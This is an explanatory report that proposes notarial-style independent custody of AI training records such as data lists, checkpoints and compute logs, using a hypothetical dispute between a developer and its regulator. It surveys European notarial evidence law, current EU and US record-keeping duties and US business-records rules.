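# Notarial registers as a model for independent custody of frontier AI training records

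## What would a notary's register hold for an AI training run?

A civil-law notary is a lawyer who holds public office and keeps the originals of private documents, such as land sales, wills and company charters, so that people can consult them if a dispute arises years later. Companies that train large AI models also produce documents that somebody may dispute, including lists of the data they used, records of how much computation they used, and reports of the tests they ran. They mostly keep these records themselves. Under notarial custody, they would deposit the records, or digital fingerprints of them, with an impartial keeper during training.

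Suppose a company called Larkfield releases a language model. It has told its regulator that training took 8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, below the legal threshold of 10²⁶, and that the training data contained no gene sequences. Two years after the release, the regulator disputes both statements. Its staff estimate from billing records that training took about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, and a former employee says that a folder of gene sequences was used in the last weeks of training. Larkfield produces logs that support its declaration, but it wrote and stored those logs itself and would face a fine if they contradicted what it declared.

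### The notary and the notary public

In France, Germany, Italy and many other civil-law countries, some transactions must go through a notary, such as the sale of land in Germany. The notary checks who the parties are, explains the document to them, watches them sign and then signs it too. The notary owes this care to all the parties, whoever pays the fee. The signed original, called the minute, usually stays with the notary in a bound or electronic series called the notarial protocol, and the parties get certified copies. A numbered and dated index, the repertory, lists every document the notary has received, so a missing entry leaves a visible gap in the numbers. A document that a public officer has drawn up in due form is an authentic instrument, and courts give it special weight as proof.

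The American notary public has a much smaller job, mainly checking a signer's identity, witnessing the signature and stamping the document, which the signer normally takes home. The United States has more than four million notaries public, most of them without legal training. Louisiana and Puerto Rico, which have civil-law traditions, are exceptions. A notary public could establish that a Larkfield manager signed the declaration on a certain day, but the data list behind it would still be on Larkfield's own disks.

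### What a training run leaves behind

A training run is one continuous process of fitting a model's parameters to data on a cluster of chips. The program takes a batch of data, measures how badly the model predicts it, calculates which way to adjust each parameter, adjusts them all slightly, and takes the next batch. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, which engineers measure in operations or chip-hours.

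Because chips fail, the training program regularly saves its state. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites 54 days of training at Meta with 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected. Each saved copy of the parameters is called a checkpoint, and it often includes the values stored by the optimizer, the part of the program that sets how far each parameter moves. Developers already make checkpoints for their own reasons, so a register would not require a new kind of record.

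The leading companies publish little about the rest. The best information comes from Apertus, a Swiss public project that documents nearly everything, though its models are far smaller than Larkfield's. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes further training of two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and shows how untidy the raw material is.

The team froze the list of datasets before each stage, because a change partway through would have made the training program silently repeat or skip documents. But the first run of the smaller model still left out the good English web text, the mathematics and the code. The files were spread across personal directories with no single manifest, and the launch scripts picked up only some of them. Later, an automatic clean-up policy deleted parts of the prepared data, which the team could regenerate from scripts. Although nobody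 was hiding anything, a list of what the staff meant to use would have been wrong about what the model read. A registrar (the impartial keeper, whoever that may be) would therefore want the list that the program actually loaded.

The register would next record the versions of the training program and its software libraries, along with settings such as the learning rate and batch size. The Apertus team pinned library versions where it had to, while the computing centre upgraded the operating system and chip drivers during the project.

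Scheduler records show which machines ran which job, and when. One training stage of the larger model ran on 512 machines in 65 segments over 463 hours. Xu and colleagues add up such segments to get a total of roughly 2 million chip-hours. They had no meter reading for the electricity used, so they estimate 1.1 gigawatt-hours by assuming that each chip module drew 560 watts.

These records also show how two honest people can arrive at different amounts of compute. Chips do no useful work while a job starts up, saves a checkpoint or stalls before a failure, and for the larger model the effective rate of progress was roughly 30% below the rate the chips sustained when running. Anyone who multiplied the chip-hours by the sustained rate would overstate the calculation by about 40%. In Larkfield's case, that error alone turns 8 × 10²⁵ operations into 1.1 × 10²⁶, the regulator's figure. They could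 also disagree about what belongs to the run. The 2 million chip-hours exclude small trial runs, testing and the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, and the whole project had an allocation of 9 million. The team also discarded that first faulty run and started again. A rule about compute has to specify whether discarded work counts, and the register would need records of it either way.

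Each test result needs a link to the exact file tested. When the Apertus team converted checkpoints for testing, the conversion silently dropped one setting, and the converted models did worse than the originals. If a test report referred only to "the model", readers couldn't tell which version had produced the results.

Finally, the register would hold records of staff decisions, such as minutes, messages and approvals. The Apertus team halved the planned data for the larger model to free machines for its next project, a reason that no checkpoint contains. If the gene sequences did go into Larkfield's model, it will matter a good deal whether someone approved them or a script picked up the wrong folder.

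Training the model again would not settle the dispute. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) point out in *SciCheck* that two honest runs of the same procedure from different random starts end with different, equally valid parameters, though a short stretch restarted from a saved checkpoint comes out almost the same. An engineer can usually rebuild ordinary software and recover its build log. For a trained model, however, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the record made during training is the only authoritative account of how a checkpoint was produced.

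### Who else holds a copy

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which keep their own records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) sorts these records by how far a customer could tamper with them. Providers already store billing data (the hardware a customer ordered and the hours of use), which customers can hardly alter. They also log power consumption and the traffic between machines, which a customer could distort by changing how the job runs, though this would probably slow it down. Providers typically cannot keep or inspect customers' code, data and settings, by design.

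| Record | What it shows | Who holds it besides the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Data lists | Which datasets, in which versions and order | Usually nobody |
| Code versions and settings | How the program ran | Usually nobody in readable form |
| Checkpoints | The state of the model at given moments | A cloud provider may store the files but does not normally inspect them |
| Scheduler and billing records | Which chips ran, and for how long | The cloud provider or computing centre |
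| Power and network records | How hard the machines worked | The cloud provider; the electricity supplier has the total for the site |
| Test results | What the model did, and when | Outside testers, if the developer used any |
| Staff decisions | Who approved what, and why | Usually nobody |

In the Larkfield dispute, an outsider therefore holds evidence about the compute, but the only evidence about the gene sequences is the employee's word and whatever Larkfield kept. If Larkfield owns its data centre, the electricity supplier may be the only outside source even for the compute, and its meter readings can't be separated by job.

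### Fourteen terabytes and thirty-two bytes

Checkpoints are too large for a register to hold in full, the way a paper register can hold documents. Han and colleagues count 14 bytes per parameter during training: 2 in the format the chips calculate with, and 12 for a more precise master copy and the optimizer's two running averages. At that rate, one checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes 14 terabytes, and a thousand take 14 petabytes. Real files can be larger. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus checkpoint took about 1.2 terabytes, or some 17 bytes per parameter. Without the optimizer state it took only 132 gigabytes, so the team kept full checkpoints only at the ends of phases. This saves a lot of disk space but weakens the evidence. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), training that resumes without the optimizer state can jump or become noisy, so a reduced checkpoint is a poor starting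 point for retracing a run.

The registrar could avoid storing files this large by keeping a digest, or hash, of each one. A digest is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file. With the common formula SHA-256, it is 32 bytes long whatever the file's size, so the digests of a thousand Larkfield checkpoints would take up 32 kilobytes. If one number in the 14 terabytes changes, so does the digest. Nobody can recover the file's content from the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. Two years later, Larkfield would hand over the file and the registrar would compute its digest again. A match would show that this is the file Larkfield had on the recorded date. *Verde* (2025), a scheme in which a referee settles disputes between parties who ran the same training program, treats the time needed to compute digests of all the checkpoints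 as negligible compared with training time.

A matching digest proves only that the file is the one deposited on the recorded date. It cannot restore a file that Larkfield has deleted or show that the file was accurate when deposited. Researchers use the term "training transcript" for the data, code, settings and checkpoints that together let someone else retrace a run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) notes that a fake transcript is not hard to make, because a cheat can declare that training began from the finished parameters.

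The register for Larkfield's run would be mostly an index. Each entry would have a number, a date, the depositor's name, the kind of record and a digest. The register could also hold small documents in full, such as settings, test reports and approvals, encrypted if necessary, while the checkpoints would stay with Larkfield. The first entry could come before training starts. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) lists what a company could disclose at that point, including the expected dates and compute, a description of the data, the cluster's location and the testers' names, and argues that companies already have all of this information. Companies may consider much of it commercially sensitive, which is a reason to deposit it rather than publish it.

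### The disputes it might serve

A compute threshold is the most natural subject for the register, because checking it means counting. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, others check the registry, and the centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. This works only if the registry is complete, so the notary's numbered index, which makes missing entries visible, may be as useful here as the documents it lists.

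Disputes over training data, which copyright owners as well as regulators could bring, depend on the list of data loaded and the preparation scripts. Questions about the date of a safety test are simpler, at least if the register entry holds both the report and the digest of the tested file. The entry would then show whether the test came before release and whether the company released the model it tested. After an accident, investigators would want to know which checkpoint was in use, what had changed since the previous one, and who had approved the change.

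Companies might also want a register for disputes among themselves over who had a method first or who copied whose model. Apertus suggests how a copying dispute could start. The finished models sometimes claim that another company made them, although Xu and colleagues found no other provider's identity in the data for the later training stages. They suspect the cause is machine-written text on the web or reasoning examples produced by other models. A rival could interpret the same behaviour as a sign of copying, and a data list registered before the dispute would answer that accusation far better than one the accused party produced afterwards.

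### Whether anyone has tried it

No published scheme appears to put the records of training runs into notarial custody, but several come close. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that developers periodically report digests of model snapshots and training data, and that a neutral computing cluster later match them against the originals. In a scheme by Nguyen and colleagues, a scientist commits digests of checkpoints to a shared ledger during training, but they tested this on models of at most 500,000 parameters. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) chains the digests of successive training steps into a ledger, which makes later tampering visible but does not show that the training was done correctly.

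The closest in spirit is a training platform from Ghent University, which *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes as a "neutral, third-party observer". Users upload data and settings, and the platform does the training, then signs a list of digests of all inputs and outputs. This is stronger than deposit because the platform observes the run directly. However, users cannot run their own code. The prototype accepts only approved workflows for small classification and regression tasks, so a frontier developer could not work inside it.

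Developers already build registers for internal use. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), every stage from training to evaluation writes a manifest beside its output and files a copy in an indexed central registry. The layout resembles a notary's register, but no outside party keeps it. Proposed national registries of AI models, such as those in *AI Model Registries* (2024), would have an outside keeper and would collect summary facts like the amount and types of training data.

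*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the online services an AI agent contacts sign receipts for what it did, on the old principle that a record carries weight when someone separate from the actor writes it. Those receipts cover the actions of finished systems, not their training. The notaries' own *AI Handbook for European Notaries* has chapters on working with AI and on copyright in notarial acts. Comparing a notary's register with a register of training runs therefore means drawing on both notarial and evidence law and technical work on verifying AI training. The comparison is an inference from deeds and wills to checkpoints and data lists, and there is no published trial to test it against.

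## How does a notary's register settle a dispute over a document?

A notary's register can settle a dispute because one signed original stays where neither party can alter it. In an invented French example, Anne Morel agrees to sell Paul Vidal her farmhouse near Avignon and the orchard beside it for €300,000.

### The sale and the altered copy

Before the signing, the notary checks both parties' identity papers and confirms that both can legally make a contract, which a minor or an adult under guardianship could not do alone. The notary also looks up who owns the land and whether it is mortgaged. The draft deed lists two plots by survey number, one for the house and one for the orchard.

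On the day, the notary reads the deed to Morel and Vidal and explains it. French rules forbid anyone to correct it by writing over a word or between the lines. Additions go in a marked note that everyone initials, and the notary records how many words the parties have struck out. Morel and Vidal sign, the notary signs after them, and the deed is then an authentic instrument.

The notary numbers the deed and enters it in the index. French tax law, reproduced on the website French Business Law, requires each entry to give the number, the date, the kind of deed, the parties' names and addresses and, for land, its description, location and price. The entry also refers to the deed's official registration, so there is a trace of the deed outside the notary's office. The original then goes into the notary's archive. According to *The notary's authentic act*, on the profession's public website, Notaires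 de France, there is only one original, and the parties receive certified copies that the notary makes from it.

Three years later, Morel claims that she sold only the house. She produces a copy that lists one plot, while Vidal's copy lists two. Both carry the notary's seal, so someone must have replaced a page in one of them. If these were the only versions, the judge would need experts on paper and ink, or witnesses who remembered the terms. Under Article 1379 of the French Civil Code, a certified copy of an authentic instrument counts as reliable, but a party can always demand to see the original while it exists. Vidal does so, and the original lists both plots on a page that Morel initialed. Her copy is now worthless as evidence, and she may face prosecution for forgery.

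The judge didn't have to decide which of the two was more honest or rely on the notary's memory of the meeting. A German judge who doubts that a deed is genuine can also ask the office that supposedly issued it, according to *The evidentiary effects of authentic acts in the Member States* (Beaumont, Fitchen and Holliday, 2016), a study for the European Parliament that compared the rules of 25 countries.

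### What the notary saw and what the parties declared

The original settles which text Morel signed, but parts of that text may still be untrue. Vidal paid €270,000 through the notary's account on the day of the signing. For the other €30,000, the deed records only Morel's acknowledgement that he had already paid her. She now claims she never received it.

Under Article 1371 of the French Civil Code, an authentic instrument proves what the public officer claims to have personally done or observed, unless someone succeeds in a special forgery action. *Authentic Acts in Europe*, from the profession's European association, Notaries of Europe, explains that for the parties' declarations, this special force covers only the fact that they made them in front of the notary. Morel would therefore need a forgery action to deny that the €270,000 passed through the notary's account, or that she acknowledged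 receiving the €30,000. Under the ordinary rules of evidence, she can still dispute that the €30,000 ever reached her, for instance with bank statements.

*Les modes de preuve administres* (2022), a French legal commentary, confirms that contesting the date of the deed takes a forgery action. The notary's own conclusions don't have this protection. Beaumont and colleagues give the example of ownership. A notary may have researched the title carefully and concluded that the seller owned the land, but the notary inferred this rather than witnessed it, so a neighbour who claims the orchard can challenge it in the ordinary way.

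Italian and German law draw much the same line. They differ more over how an opponent can attack the protected part.

| Rule | What the deed fully proves | How an opponent attacks that proof | What has no special force |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Civil Code, Article 1371 | What the officer claims to have personally done or observed | Special forgery action (*inscription de faux*) | The truth of what the parties declared |
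| Italy, Civil Code, Article 2700 | That this officer drew up the document, that the parties made the declarations, and what else the officer did or witnessed | Special forgery action (*querela di falso*) | The truth of what the parties declared |
| Germany, Code of Civil Procedure, Section 415 | That the parties made the declarations in the deed | Ordinary evidence that the officer recorded them wrongly | The truth of what the parties declared |
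| Germany, Code of Civil Procedure, Section 418 | Other facts that the officer recorded from personal perception | Ordinary evidence that the recorded fact is wrong | Facts the officer did not perceive, unless a statute provides otherwise |

Beaumont and colleagues describe the French forgery action as cumbersome. In the most serious form of the action, the public prosecutor takes the notary before a criminal court, but a party can also allege falsification without accusing the notary of misconduct. In Italy the prosecutor must take part, and the judge first asks whoever produced the deed whether they still want to rely on it. The challenger has to prove that the deed is false, and it stays in effect until the final judgment.

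Germany has no special action for challenging a notarial deed. According to Notaries of Europe, an opponent can attack the deed in any case where someone produces it, or bring a separate claim for a declaration. Under Section 415, as translated in *Legal Evidence in Germany*, "evidence proving that the transaction has been improperly recorded is admissible." This is easier than in France or Italy, but the opponent still has to prove the error, not just raise a doubt about it.

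Article 2700 of the Italian Civil Code makes a deed full proof of "the declarations of the parties". Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, has clarified that this means the act of declaring. In a 2018 order, which La Nuova Procedura Civile reports in *Atto pubblico*, it left the content of the declarations to the judge's assessment. In a 2024 order, which Foroeuropeo summarises in *Documentale (prova)*, it gave a police report full force for what happened in front of the officer, but not for facts the officer had learned from other people or established by later inquiries.

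A registrar of training records would often be in the police officer's position. Suppose a Larkfield manager goes to a notary and declares that training took 8 × 10²⁵ operations. The deed would prove that the manager declared this on that day, and Larkfield could hardly deny it later, but the regulator could still dispute the number with ordinary evidence. If the notary instead watched a technician compute the digest of a checkpoint file and recorded the result, the digest would have the stronger protection in France and Italy because the notary had observed it, and Section 418 would cover it in Germany.

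Adding up the chip-hours in Larkfield's logs falls somewhere between recording what the notary saw and recording what a party supplied. The notary would do the sum personally, but from Larkfield's figures, so the total could be no more reliable than the logs. A registrar's certificate should therefore separate what the registrar saw from what the developer supplied, since a court may treat them very differently.

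This force depends on the notary being a public officer acting within the office's powers. Under Article 1370 of the French Civil Code, as translated by French Business Law, a deed from an officer who lacked the power to draw it up, or who got the form wrong, counts only as a private document, and only if the parties signed it. If a company set itself up as registrar without holding public office, its records would start with that lower status. They might still persuade a judge, but an opponent could contest them without bringing a forgery action.

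### Originals, deposits and sealed envelopes

French notaries can also draw up a deed *en brevet*, which means that the party keeps the only signed original. They use this form for simple, short-lived documents such as powers of attorney. The deed is still an authentic instrument, but the notary keeps only an entry in the index. If Morel held a power of attorney to rent out her brother's land, and altered it so that she could sell the land too, the index would show the date, the kind of document and the names, but not which powers her brother gave her.

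A register that holds only digests of Larkfield's files resembles the index entry for a deed *en brevet*, because Larkfield keeps the files. But unlike the index entry, a digest would expose an altered file. Neither a digest nor an index entry could replace a lost document, whereas Vidal could order another copy of his deed if he lost the one he had.

People also bring notaries documents they have written themselves, often to fix the date. Two people who sign a private contract can agree to backdate it, so courts are careful about using its date against outsiders. Under Article 1377 of the French Civil Code, the date becomes certain against third parties only on the day someone officially registers the contract, the day a signatory dies, or the day a public officer records its substance in an authentic instrument. One way to get such an instrument is to deposit the contract with a notary,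 who draws up a short deed of deposit, attaches the contract and files both among the originals.

The deposit does not change the document's status. Beaumont and colleagues note that in the Czech Republic, a private will deposited with a notary is still a private will, though a safely kept one. Private documents prove much less. Under Article 2702 of the Italian Civil Code, which *Della scrittura privata* reproduces, a signed private document fully proves only that its statements came from the person who signed it, and only if that person accepts the signature or the law treats it as accepted. An Italian notary can remove doubt about the signature by checking the signer's identity and watching the signing, but this does not prove that the text is true.

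If Larkfield had deposited its data list this way, the regulator would know that Larkfield had not rewritten it after the dispute began. But if Larkfield had left the folder of gene sequences out of the list it deposited, the folder would still be missing from that list two years later.

The notary does not see the text of a sealed will, which French law calls a mystic will. The testator brings a sealed envelope to the notary and declares, in front of two witnesses, that it contains their will. The notary records this on the envelope, along with the date and a description of the envelope, and everyone signs. Beaumont and colleagues treat the writing on the envelope as the authentic instrument. The notary can vouch for the envelope and the testator's declaration, but not for the will inside.

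After the testator's death, a notary opens the envelope and records the will's condition. For handwritten wills, Beaumont and colleagues list what this record should describe, including the paper size, ink colour and number of lines. In Italy a secret will becomes an authentic instrument when the notary publishes it after the death. German law also lets a testator hand the notary an open or closed document and declare it to be their will.

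The sealed will is the closest notarial precedent for a sealed deposit, in which the registrar would hold Larkfield's encrypted records and open them only under set conditions. The registrar could attest when the file arrived and that it had not changed since, but the file might contain the wrong records or nothing useful. A developer with something to hide might benefit from depositing such a file, whereas a testator who seals a blank sheet defeats only his or her own wishes.

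### What keeps the register honest

Quebec's former notarial statute, which LégisQuébec publishes, defined a notary's records as the originals together with their index. An inspector can check one against the other. If the index lists a number with no matching deed, a deed is missing, and any deed the index doesn't list may have been inserted later. French rules require numbered and officially stamped pages in a notary's index. Notaries may keep the index on loose leaves, and without those marks someone could swap a leaf.

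Numbering cannot reveal a sale that the parties never brought to the notary. The law deals with this separately by making the deed necessary. In Italy, Beaumont and colleagues explain, a buyer whose purchase lacks the proper form cannot enter it in the public register, and German land registries also require authentic instruments. This gives buyers a reason to go to a notary. A register of training records would probably need a similar condition, such as a rule that a company may not release a model without an entry, because developers otherwise have no such reason to deposit their records.

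In France, the local chambers of notaries audit every notary office's accounts once a year, and the profession's national council can send inspectors without warning. German notaries answer to the president of the regional court, whose inspectors usually visit every four years. Inspectors can read the index and check some of the originals without knowing whether any particular deed is in dispute.

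The register also has to remain available after the notary leaves or dies. French decree 71-942 (1971), in its 2009 version, gives a departing notary fifteen days from the successor's oath to hand over the originals, indexes, accounts and client files. The two notaries sign a summary inventory, and a copy goes to the disciplinary chamber. If an office closes for good, the justice minister decides which other notary receives its records. When a notary dies, only the public prosecutor or the local chamber's syndic, the officer who brings its disciplinary cases, can ask for seals on the originals and the index. In each case, somebody outside the office knows where the records should be. A register of training runs could copy this arrangement directly, since AI companies also merge and close, and a private registrar might too.

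Notaries are liable for professional errors and must carry insurance, and in France the whole profession also backs each member through a common fund. Some notaries have falsified deeds despite the penalties, which in France can reach fifteen years in prison and a fine of €225,000. *Les modes de preuve administres* connects the severity of the French penalties to the special trust that people place in a public officer.

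Finally, notarial records last a long time. French notaries keep their originals for 75 years and then pass them to the public archives. For deeds in Germany's newer electronic system, the notary keeps the paper original for 30 years and the electronic version remains available for 100. By contrast, an automatic clean-up policy deleted parts of the Apertus team's prepared training data. Few disputes about a model would arise after 75 years, but one could arise after two or three, by which time a company might have deleted the files to save disk space.

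### From bound books to electronic archives

Notaries in northern Italian cities kept registers in the twelfth century. The oldest surviving one, by Giovanni Scriba of Genoa, begins in 1154. According to a guide from the Département de Vaucluse, in southern France, the Italian idea was that one man with public authority could make private documents authentic with his mark or signature alone. Southern France adopted this idea while the north had other practices, and the idea slowly spread across the country.

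Early notaries often kept only brief notes of a transaction and gave the full document to the client. If the client altered it, the notes might not be detailed enough to reveal the change. In 1503, Queen Isabella's rules for Castile required notaries to write the full text in a bound book, read it to the parties and get their signatures before issuing any copy. A court could then compare a disputed copy with the book word for word, as the judge did with Morel's.

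In March 1803, France put its notaries under a single national law, the *Loi du 25 ventose an XI*. Article 19 made notarial deeds proof in court and enforceable. The original wording of the 1804 Civil Code, which Criminocorpus reproduces in *Le Code civil* (2023), made an authentic instrument full proof of the agreement it contained. The present text, which dates from 2016, refers instead to what the officer personally did or observed, so the article itself now states the limit on the deed's force.

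The move to electronic records has raised the question of what counts as the original. Under French law, as translated in French Business Law's *Written evidence*, an electronic document has the same value as paper if its author is identifiable and the way it is stored guarantees its integrity. A decree of August 2005 revised the rules on notarial deeds, effective February 2006, and the first electronic deed followed in 2008. Notaries now store these deeds in a central archive run by the profession. The archive has to work on a large scale. The *Rapport annuel du notariat 2022*, published by the profession's national council, the Conseil supérieur du notariat, counted 17,315 notaries and 5.52 million deeds.

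In France, the notary's electronic signature at the end of a deed also covers the annexes, according to a written question in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. A one-page deed could therefore cover an annexed list of training data with millions of lines, without a separate signature on the list.

German notaries have used a common electronic archive since 2022. The notary scans the signed paper original, adds an electronic signature and stores the encrypted file in the archive. The Federal Chamber of Notaries operates the archive but cannot read the files. The electronic version has the same legal standing as the paper one. In Spain, a 2023 law introduced an electronic version of the notarial protocol, but the paper original prevails if the two differ.

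Quebec's 2023 reform goes further by providing for notaries to receive and keep their originals in electronic form, with paper as a temporary exception (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2023). Individual notaries still draw up the deeds, but their professional body runs and pays for a central digital register that stores the originals. Training records exist only as files, so a registrar would have no paper version to consult, and the rules would have to specify from the start which stored file counts as the original.

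## What must developers record today, and how much do their own logs prove?

None of the main AI laws requires a developer to place its training records with an independent keeper. As of December 2026, the European Union and California require developers of the largest models to write certain documents, send some of them to a public office and keep the rest themselves. A court will usually consider records that a company wrote and stored itself, but how much it trusts them depends on why the company made them and whether any are missing.

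### What the rules ask for

The EU AI Act has the broadest list of what developers must record. Under Article 53, companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU must draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date, with an exemption for some open models. An annex sets the minimum content, which includes the training process, where the data came from and how the company selected it, the number of arithmetic operations, the training time, and the known or estimated energy use. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, can ask to see the documentation. The public gets only a summary of the content used for training.

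Larkfield's documentation would therefore have to cover both disputed points, the compute and the data. But Larkfield would write this description itself, and the annex doesn't require the underlying logs, such as the list of files the training program loaded.

Developers can show that they comply by signing the EU's Code of Practice. Its transparency chapter asks them to keep each version of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, and to protect it from "unintended alterations". That wording covers a disk failure or a careless edit, but not a manager deliberately changing a figure.

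Stricter duties apply from 10²⁵ operations, which Larkfield exceeds on either side's figures. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, summarises the Code's safety chapter, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Each report must include a root cause analysis and describe the chain of events, and the company must keep the documentation for at least five years. Independent evaluators should get enough documentation, which may include training data, to assess the model, and the Code recommends giving them at least twenty business days of access before release. The Code doesn't make evaluators custodians of these records.

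California's law, SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Larkfield dispute. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. Every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If a company blacks out part of a document it publishes under the law, it must keep the full text for five years. Fines for large developers can reach $1 million per violation.

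SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A developer therefore can't leave out the stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, which answers one of the questions the Apertus project raised. The definition does not mention abandoned runs. The law also doesn't require developers to file their compute total or keep the scheduler records behind it. If Larkfield calculates that it used 8 × 10²⁵ operations, it will conclude that SB 53 does not apply to it and will have no reason under the law to keep the records that could prove it wrong.

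The law protects people like Larkfield's former employee. Kodama and Chen explain that an employer may not retaliate against California-based staff who tell a government agency, or a colleague with authority to investigate, about what they reasonably believe to be a violation.

New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

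Congress has not passed a comparable law. The FRONTIER Act was introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call the revised version the least prescriptive of three serious frontier AI bills, with no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

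The July text, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year and give the auditor access to all the records reasonably necessary for the job. However, the developer could forbid the auditor to take notes or to copy or remove documents, and could insist that the auditor read everything on its premises. The developer would have to keep the full audit report for as long as it had a frontier model deployed, plus five years. The government would get a redacted copy, but a separate clause would require developers to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions, so it is unclear which version of the audit report the department would receive.

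For the very largest developers, the July text adds a licensed verification organisation that would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the government would not rely on the company to forward it.

| Rule | What the developer must record | For how long | Who holds it | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Training process, data sources, compute, energy, test results | Ten years, under the Code's transparency chapter | The developer, and an EU representative if the developer is based elsewhere | The AI Office and national authorities on request; the public sees a summary of the data |
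| EU Code, safety chapter | Risk assessments, incidents and their causes | At least five years for incident records | The developer; the AI Office receives reports | The AI Office; outside evaluators, as far as their work requires |
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework, release reports, incidents, summaries of internal risk | Five years for blacked-out text | The developer; the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries | The public sees the framework and release reports |
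| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California, with a more detailed framework | Similar to California | Similar to California, with New York authorities | Similar to California |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July text) | Safety framework, audit reports, incidents, summaries of internal risk | Deployment plus five years for audit reports; five years for blacked-out text | The developer; the Commerce Department receives copies of some reports | Auditors, under the developer's security rules; federal officials and some state attorneys general |

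Article 54 of the AI Act comes closest to outside custody. A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years and shows it to the authorities on request. If Larkfield is an American company, its representative would hold a copy from the day Larkfield entered the European market. If Larkfield later changed a figure in its own copy, the two copies would differ, as Morel's and Vidal's did.

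The representative is a weak substitute for a notary, though. Larkfield chooses and pays the representative, who must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office if they have reason to think Larkfield is breaking its obligations. But the representative never watches the training and has only Larkfield's description of it.

The company also sends incident reports and risk summaries to the government, and it can't alter the government's copies afterwards. These documents would help in a dispute about an accident, but they wouldn't show which files Larkfield's training program read in the last weeks of training.

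### Records that favour the company that wrote them

Under Article 1363 of the French Civil Code, nobody can create a title (a document that proves a right) for themselves. A builder who claims that a client ordered extra work can't prove it with their own invoice, because the client never agreed to the invoice and the builder could have put any amount on it.

France's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, has held that this rule covers legal acts, such as contracts, but not plain facts. Under Article 1358, a party can prove a fact by any means unless a statute provides otherwise. The number of operations in a training run is a fact, so a French judge could read Larkfield's logs and decide how much to believe.

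French law gives a company's records more weight against the company than in its favour. Under Article 1378, registers and documents that professionals are required to keep have the same evidential weight against their author as a signed private document. An opponent who relies on them must also accept the entries that hurt the opponent's case. The AI Act's technical documentation seems likely to fall under this article, though no court appears to have decided the question. If it does, a figure in that documentation would be stronger evidence against Larkfield than for it.

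American courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof that it is true. They do so because the other side can't question the person who made the statement. This rule would exclude business records, including log entries, so Federal Rule of Evidence 803(6) makes an exception for them.

To use the exception, a company must show that someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event. It must also show that it kept the record in the course of its regular activity and that making such records was its regular practice. A custodian can testify to this or sign a certificate. The other side can then try to show that the record is untrustworthy because of the source of the information or the way the company prepared it.

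The reasoning is that companies depend on their routine records to run the business, so errors would hurt them. An engineer who records failed chips wants the list to be right because someone has to replace those chips. The argument is much weaker for a document written mainly to protect the company.

The Supreme Court drew this line in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943). A train had struck Howard Hoffman's car at a crossing in Massachusetts, injuring him and killing his wife. Two days later, the train's engineer gave a signed statement to a railroad official and a state official. The engineer died before the trial, and the railroad wanted to use the statement in its defence under a 1936 federal law that admitted records made in the regular course of any business.

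The Court refused to admit the report. The railroad's business was running trains, and the Court found that the "primary utility" of accident reports like this one was "in litigating, not in railroading". The railroad argued that it took such statements regularly, but the Court didn't think this was enough. If it were, any company could get its own version of events into evidence by making a habit of writing it down.

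Later law has softened this rule considerably. The Federal Rules of Evidence, which took effect in 1975, stopped asking what counts as a company's real business and adopted a broader test of trustworthiness. That same year, in *Lewis v. Baker*, a federal appeals court admitted a railroad's reports on an injured brakeman. The employees who wrote them had not been involved in the accident, and he could not have sued them. The railroad also had to report accidents to a federal regulator, so it had reasons to make the reports besides preparing for a lawsuit. A 2014 amendment clarified that the opponent must show a record is untrustworthy, so the company does not first have to prove that it is trustworthy.

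So a company's interest in the outcome no longer automatically excludes its records from evidence. Judges still look closely at anything a company wrote because it expected a dispute, and they would be much more skeptical of a report written for Larkfield's lawyers than of a log its engineers used every day.

The American rule is also one-sided. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a party's own statement is not hearsay when the opponent offers it. The regulator could quote a Larkfield engineer's message about the gene sequences without showing that anyone made such records regularly, as long as the engineer wrote it within the scope of the job. Larkfield would need Rule 803(6), or some other exception, to use the same engineer's written denial.

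### What a digest proves in court

Before a court considers whether a record is true, the party offering it must show that the record is what they claim it is. For electronic records, this used to require a technician's testimony, often about something nobody seriously disputed. Since December 2017, two additions to Federal Rule of Evidence 902 have allowed a written certificate instead.

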